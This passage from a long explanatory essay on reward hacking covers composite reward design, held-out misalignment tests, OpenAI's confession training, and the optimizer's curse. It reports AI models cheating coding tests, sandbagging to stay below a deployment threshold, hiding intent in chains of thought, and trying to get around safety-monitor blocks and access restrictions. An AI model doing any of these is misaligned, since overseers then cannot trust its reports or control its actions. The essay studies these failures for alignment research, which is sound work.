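|---|---|---|---|---|---|
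| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| Credit only for both | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

When trained on the sum of correctness and the brevity reward, the larger model learned to write a nine-token template containing a guess. Short correct solutions existed, but the model no longer explored enough to find them. Its score of 0.220 is well above the untrained model's 0.076, probably because the untrained model kept hitting the 512-token limit. The damage is clear only in comparison with the score of 0.634 from training on correctness alone.

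Lowering the weight on the second reward did not reliably fix the problem. On the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the reward for negative answers. At every weight, the model ended up giving nearly all negative answers, and only 2 or 3 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 31 per cent when it was trained on correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed the collapse. On the larger model, though, a weight of 0.1 did almost no harm, so a weight tuned on one model could not be relied on for the other.

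With negative answers, the constraint failed because its target was incompatible with the task. If half of all answers must be negative but only 5 per cent of the correct answers are, at least 45 per cent must be wrong. With brevity, the target was achievable, and the weight on brevity fell to zero soon after the model passed it. The model then trained on correctness alone, but it never recovered. By then almost every response was probably a bare guess, which left few worked solutions for training to reinforce.

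A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either, because the model still collapsed when the penalty was weak and learned little when it was strong.

Some of the other combinations did better in other settings. When Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with a brevity reward, the constraint kept accuracy above 60 per cent, about the same as the gate, although training on correctness alone reached 77 per cent. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 82 per cent of its correctness-only accuracy when the sum included a reward for brevity, but only 6 per cent when it included one for negative answers instead.

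These auxiliary rewards were synthetic, and a model could earn them on any problem without working through it. This makes the experiment a severe test, because most secondary terms are harder to satisfy. But an ethics term can have the same weakness. In 2022, Anthropic found that its early assistants had learned to refuse requests, which was an easy way to appear harmless.

### What a gate changes

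The gate in the last row gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when the primary one is satisfied:

C = M × (1 + λS) / (1 + λ).

With λ at 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. On Qwen3-4B, this cut average response length by 44 per cent, while pass@4 fell only from 0.634 to 0.581. In a programming version that rewarded fast code, pass@4 was 0.595 with the gate, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.350 with the sum. With the gate, the programs also ran about 11 per cent faster than with correctness alone.

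The "credit only for both" rule looks similar but gives no reward for a long correct answer. On a hard problem, the model then has little to learn from until it happens to produce an answer that is both correct and short.

A gated objective is still a new proxy. Suppose the model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time with a long answer and 50 per cent of the time with a short one, and a correct answer earns 0.5 if it is long and 1 if it is short. The long answer then earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the short one 0.5, so the objective favours the short answer even though it lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. In general, the objective favours a shorter answer as long as the chance of success doesn't fall by more than a factor of 1 + λ. In the experiments, the smaller model's accuracy changed little as λ went from 0.25 to 4, so this problem did not occur there, but the formula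 does not prevent it.

The designer must also choose which reward to put first. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, because they expect that exploits tend to be unusual behaviour. This method selected correctness every time. They acknowledge that a reward can move the policy very little and still be misaligned with the true goal.

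A gate on M is the wrong choice if a model can obtain M dishonestly. For a coding agent, M might be passing tests and S a judgement that the attempt was sincere. With λ at 1 and a perfect judge, an agent that cheats its way past the tests gets a reward of 0.5 every time, while an honest agent that solves 35 per cent of the problems, like the model in Wong and colleagues' experiments, averages only 0.35. Multiplying M by S works better, because cheating then gets no reward under a perfect judge. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, cheating averages 0.1 and honest work averages 0.35 × 0.9, or about 0.32.

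The right combination therefore depends on how acceptable the designer finds a response that satisfies only M. A long correct answer is acceptable, so brevity can be a bonus given only to correct answers. Cheating by a program is unacceptable, so sincerity has to be a condition for any reward, much as tax law requires a legitimate purpose before it grants a benefit. A constraint suits cases in between, where the designer can name a sufficient level of S and knows the task allows it. However, a constraint on an average, such as Dai and colleagues' limit on harm, can be met even if rare responses are disastrous.

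### When a composite beats the original proxy

The theorems rule out only a perfect proxy, not a better one, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats C and G symmetrically, so it also counts behaviour that is excellent by G but scores badly on C. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, and that its failure to do so isn't much of a hazard. They still recommend that developers treat a learned reward as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, and validate the policy before using it.

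Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding definition. They count a proxy that correlates with G under the starting policy as hacked only if the policy that maximises it does worse on G than the starting policy. If pass@4 measures G, the summed objective on Qwen3-4B counts as hacked when the second reward is for negative answers, since pass@4 falls from 0.076 to 0.041, but not when it is for brevity, since pass@4 rises to 0.220. Neither result would satisfy a developer who could have had 0.634, so C should be compared with M at the same optimisation pressure.

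Under weak pressure, that comparison depends on correlations. For a small KL divergence from the starting policy, optimising C raises average G by approximately

r × σ_G × √(2 × KL),

where r is the correlation between C and G among the starting policy's responses and σ_G is the standard deviation of G. The composite therefore beats M at first if it correlates better with G. A small positive λ improves the correlation if

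r_SG > r_MG × r_MS,

where r_SG is the correlation between S and G, and so on. Suppose M correlates at 0.6 with G and at 0.5 with S. Then S has to correlate with G at more than 0.3. A measure that correlates with G at 0.2 is positively related to quality, yet rewarding it would make C worse and penalising it would make C better. Answer length can be like this, since longer answers are often somewhat better but a reward model may already give length too much credit.

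In hiring, the integrity test easily meets the condition because it is almost unrelated to the ability test. The condition can also explain why a second measure helps when M gives two cases the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a grader that checks only results and gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A second score based on the reasoning separates them, but one based on the tone of the answer may not.

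Under strong pressure, the overall correlation matters less than which behaviours have the highest C, and with heavy-tailed error this can happen even at a tiny KL divergence. A designer therefore has to ask what the easiest way is for a policy to score well on S. In the content feed, the optimiser could raise diversity only by making the feed more diverse, and the composite ended 3.2 points higher than M alone. In the mathematics experiment, the easiest way to shorten a response was to stop reasoning about the problem.

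The same S can help early in training and do harm later, as Li and colleagues' simulation of their two-way model shows. The policy starts out mostly failing at both rewards. Training on the sum first makes it more likely to work on the task, and true value rises. Only afterwards does the policy come to favor the brief answer. A developer who stopped when true value peaked would have kept most of the benefit, but finding that peak requires some measure of G other than C.

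### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers usually revise a secondary term repeatedly, watching what the system does, adding a penalty for whatever went wrong and training again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this process has a predictable weakness, which he called the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid a harmful plan that the system's objective favours, the system is likely to choose the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover.

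In one of his examples, a system whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. If the designers forbid heroin, the system looks for another drug with the same effect. The tax client who keeps her company open for 366 days because a rule requires a year does something similar. On this view, a penalty leaves the underlying problem in place, because the objective still favours the kind of outcome that made the first plan attractive.

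One reply is that the exploits that outscore honest work may run out. Suppose honest work earns 10 points and the available exploits earn 14, 13, 12 and 9. After three penalties, honest work has the highest score, and the designer can ignore the fourth exploit. Making honest work more rewarding, for example by including easier problems in training, reduces the number of penalties needed. This reply is strong for a narrow task with few ways to cheat, but weak for an agent that can run arbitrary programs, since there may be thousands of exploits worth between 10 and 14 points, and more become available as the agent gains skills and tools.

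A penalty can also be broader than the failure that prompted it. A rule against giving people heroin still permits other drugs, but requiring people's consent to whatever the system does to them would cover most of those too. Legislators attempt this in tax law with general anti-avoidance rules. However, a broad term needs a judge, and the system can then exploit the judge's errors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more optimistic about revising the objective. In their model, a designer who keeps changing the objective in response to the current state of the world can gain from the optimiser, even under adversarial assumptions about its behaviour. In the content feed, the designer could optimise revenue and engagement until all four attributes were at 5, then notice that diversity and well-being were falling and change the objective. The designer never needs a complete objective, as long as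 they can observe the omitted attributes in time and reverse the damage.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also gives a guarantee. Under its assumptions, the policy that maximises a reward function repaired with feedback does at least as well on G as the reference policy, so the repaired function isn't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This is much weaker than a guarantee that no exploits remain.

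*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that researchers should expect every reward function to diverge from what people want, and should design for that. It draws an analogy with economists, who accept that people can't write a contract for every contingency, partly because some information arrives only later, and who study how to write the best incomplete one. On this view, designers can accept Yudkowsky's argument as a reason not to rely on penalties alone and still include a penalty that works.

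All of these replies assume that someone notices the failures. Suppose reviewers can recognise half of the exploits that score higher than honest work. They penalise each one they find until only exploits they can't recognise remain, and training settles on one of those. Wang and Huang conjecture that this problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because their work becomes longer, more complicated and harder to evaluate. Even if the share of recognisable exploits stays fixed, the number of reported failures falls to zero while the system still uses an exploit, so a developer can't use that number to decide when to stop adding penalties.

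## Checking intent without rewarding it: confessions and held-out measures

A developer who can't rely on the number of reported failures could use a measure of intent that isn't part of the objective, because training doesn't directly reward distorting it.

### A second proxy in reserve

Garrabrant suggests in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that someone with two proxies whose errors are independent can optimise one and use the other to estimate the true value. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside some data for testing.

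In the hiring example, the employer hired the top 1 per cent on one noisy reading. Those people averaged 5.33 on that reading but had an expected G of only 1.33. A second reading of the same people with independent error will average 1.33, because its error did not affect who was hired. If the two errors correlate at 0.8, the second reading will average 4.53 and hide most of the shortfall.

Keeping the second reading in reserve gives the employer an accurate estimate but lowers expected G by 0.36, since averaging both readings before hiring would have raised it to 1.69.

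The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that, for AI systems, it is usually better to keep a misalignment test out of training and use it only to screen the finished models. Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what the developer wants. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, but a slight change to any failing model would let it pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass, and still only about 10 per cent of the models will be aligned. If the developer trains without the penalty and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 will pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

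The post's conclusion that training against such a detector is "doomed" is too strong, since penalties from a judge reduced cheating in some of Wong and colleagues' experiments. Discarding models is also expensive, because the developer in this example needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one pass. The post concedes that if only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2 per cent. A commenter adds that the methods on the list may all work or all fail together, in which case trying another one achieves little.

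*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. It argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others when held out. In the example, if training on a different proxy raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 50 per cent without affecting the test, 90 per cent of the models that passed would be aligned, and it would take two runs on average to get a pass.

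### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to have a model report on its own intent. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession, a separate report on whether the answer followed the letter and spirit of the model's instructions. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction that applied, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

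During training, a reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats to pass a coding test therefore keeps its reward for passing and can get more reward by admitting what it did. Training still optimises the confession, so the confession isn't strictly a held-out check. But training doesn't reward the answer for looking honest or the confession for making the answer look good.

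OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using relatively little computation and data, and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke scheming, test hacking, broken instructions and hallucinations. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. From OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model complied. If so, the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. It would be 8.8 per cent, for example, if the model had broken its instructions half of the time.

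The researchers also tested what happens when the reward is easy to exploit. They asked for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter about trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge, a weaker model that was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting wrong answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

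*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the incentives. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10 per cent chance of passing honestly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half of the time. Confessing honestly still has the higher expected reward if the judge accepts a true admission more than half of the time, which is likely because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

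Their follow-up, published in January 2026, compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to report its misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective. Even before training, its reports were mostly correct when it had behaved well.

Results on one test, for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), appeared to get worse. The model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the missed cases, its confession mentioned submitting wrong answers but not the aim of staying below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the motive is the most important part of a check on intent.

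Li, Phuong and Tan obtained a related result with a simpler method in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). They trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned after sabotage tasks, these models were more likely to reveal hidden harmful objectives, even under pressure to conceal them.

### What confessions leave uncorrected

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions expose bad behaviour without preventing it. Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 coding tasks and confesses to 180 of them. Its developers can examine those 180 answers and fix the tests that allowed the cheating. Until they do, all 200 answers keep their full reward, and training continues to reinforce cheating.

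The developers might instead deduct reward from every answer whose confession admits cheating. This would put the confession back into the objective, and the model could get more reward by not admitting that it cheated. Repairing the tests is safer because it also removes the reward for cheating that the model did not confess.

Training the confession can also change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that the same weights produce both, so honesty training could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. Its method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers. The change could also help, if it made the answers more honest.

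A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post objects, more basically, that the worrying failures are those a human reviewer would struggle to notice, and that for these a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the answer itself. If the judge accepts a true admission 90 per cent of the time and a false denial 95 per cent of the time, denying gets more reward. Another commenter replies that models tolerate some error in the honesty reward if they already have a strong tendency to report truthfully. This answers the objection well for random error, but a third commenter points out that the error here would be consistent, because a model that reports what a reviewer would conclude gets rewarded whether the reviewer is right or wrong.

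The evidence so far is consistent with both sides. In the word-count experiment, the judge could easily verify a failure once the model had pointed it out. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations in its tests to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model failed to detect. If that is right, the model was rarely hiding violations deliberately, but the developers still don't learn of the ones it missed.

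Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues found that in many of their tests a monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some. Many of those tests measured the influence of hints or biases rather than wrongdoing, which put confessions at a disadvantage. Confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning. But a confession has a fixed structure and may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought can reveal by accident.

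### How selection wears out a check

A check can lose its independence even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer completes several training runs, scores each resulting model on a held-out honesty test and keeps the one with the highest score. Because of the optimizer's curse, that score probably overstates the model's honesty.

If all the runs are equally honest and the test's errors are independent and normal, the expected inflation is the average of the highest of k draws from a normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general formula, which for standard normal errors is

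inflation = ∫ x × k × F(x)^(k−1) × f(x) dx,

where f is the normal density and F is the probability of a draw below x. The result is 1.54 standard deviations for k = 10 and 2.51 for k = 100. If every run is honest on 90 per cent of tasks and the test contains 225 tasks, the standard deviation of the error is 2 percentage points. The best of 10 runs will then score about 93 per cent, and the best of 100 about 95 per cent.

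If the runs differ in true honesty, selection also finds more honest ones. When true honesty and the error have equal variance, the best-scoring of 10 runs is 1.09 standard deviations more honest than average, and its score overstates its honesty by another 1.09. For 100 runs, both figures are 1.77. The developer needs a fresh test to find out how honest the selected run is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points. Some of that gain could reflect real differences between versions.

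With normal error, the leak grows slowly. Going from 10 equally good runs to 100 adds less than one standard deviation to the winner's average error. With heavy-tailed error, it grows much faster. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², as in the earlier reward-model example, the average error is 2, but the winner's average error is 5.7 with 10 equally good runs and 17.7 with 100.

Even so, selection applies much weaker optimisation pressure than training. Choosing the best of k runs makes any outcome at most k times as likely as it is in a single run, much as a quantiliser limits the probability of disaster. If one run in 10,000 produces a model that deceives the test, the best of 100 runs has at most a 1 per cent chance of being such a model. Training on the test has no such limit, because it can turn a rare way of fooling the test into the model's normal behaviour.

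Selecting a run with a test and training on the test also differ in how much information they reveal about it. Choosing one run out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits about the test's results. Training on a pass-or-fail score for each of 100,000 responses can convey up to 100,000 bits, which gives the model far more opportunity to learn the test's errors. When developers study each result before designing the next run, the amount conveyed is somewhere in between.

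A check can also enter training by mistake. Many developers avoid rewarding the chain of thought so that they can keep using it to detect bad intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's warning that optimising the chain of thought directly can lead a model to hide its intent. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI made a similar mistake and concluded that it had probably done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found OpenAI's evidence largely but not entirely reassuring.

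The surest protection is a test that did not exist during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such tests. In the first, after a safety monitor blocked a command, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the second, when the models met a warning or an access restriction in their working environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of trials and Astra in 19 per cent.

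OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. A new test also doesn't stay new for long, because once OpenAI uses the results to decide how to train the next model, OpenAI is selecting on the test.

### Treating the objective as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes another way to keep intent out of the objective. The system treats the objective it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and acts cautiously where that evidence is lacking.

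In their example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and lava itself doesn't affect the score. On a new map, the robot can reach the target in 4 steps through lava or 8 steps around it. The lava route scores 6 and the detour scores 2, so a robot that follows the objective literally drives through the lava.

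A robot using inverse reward design considers what else Alice might have meant. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(M | G) ∝ exp(β × average G from optimising M in the training environment).

Here M is the objective Alice wrote, G is a candidate for what she wants, and β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate. A candidate becomes unlikely if the robot's training behaviour would have been bad under it. Candidates that differ only in the value they give lava remain as likely as they were, because the training maps had no lava.

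Suppose lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The route through it averages 6 points, so a robot that maximised the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible value, here −10. The lava route then scores −4, and the robot goes around. The robot would also avoid new terrain that was valuable, such as a giant pot of gold.

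The same reasoning helped against a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the new map one misclassified lava as the target. Alice's objective could have relied on either sensor without changing the robot's behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a square that both classified as the target.

In simulations, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. The method also worked when the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square and Alice's objective was a linear function of them. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and could mistake it for the target.

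The method needs a list of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true goal, and these experiments considered only linear ones. It also assumes that the designer's errors are not systematic. Worst-case planning also requires choosing which outcome counts as zero, and the result depends on that choice. Setting zero at the average conditions in training gave the best results, and this favours familiar routes much as a distance penalty does.

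Inverse reward design assumes that the objective worked well in training, which is harder to satisfy for a chatbot. If a reward based on thumbs-up ratings already produces flattery during training, the method would count that flattery as evidence that the developers wanted it. It can protect against a designer forgetting about lava, but not against an objective that already failed on the training maps.

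Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the designer compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that would reveal most about the true one. Their method did substantially better than the original method in test environments, and could infer a non-linear goal from questions about linear reward functions. The designer's answer can settle the value of lava only if the two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in a situation the designer considers.
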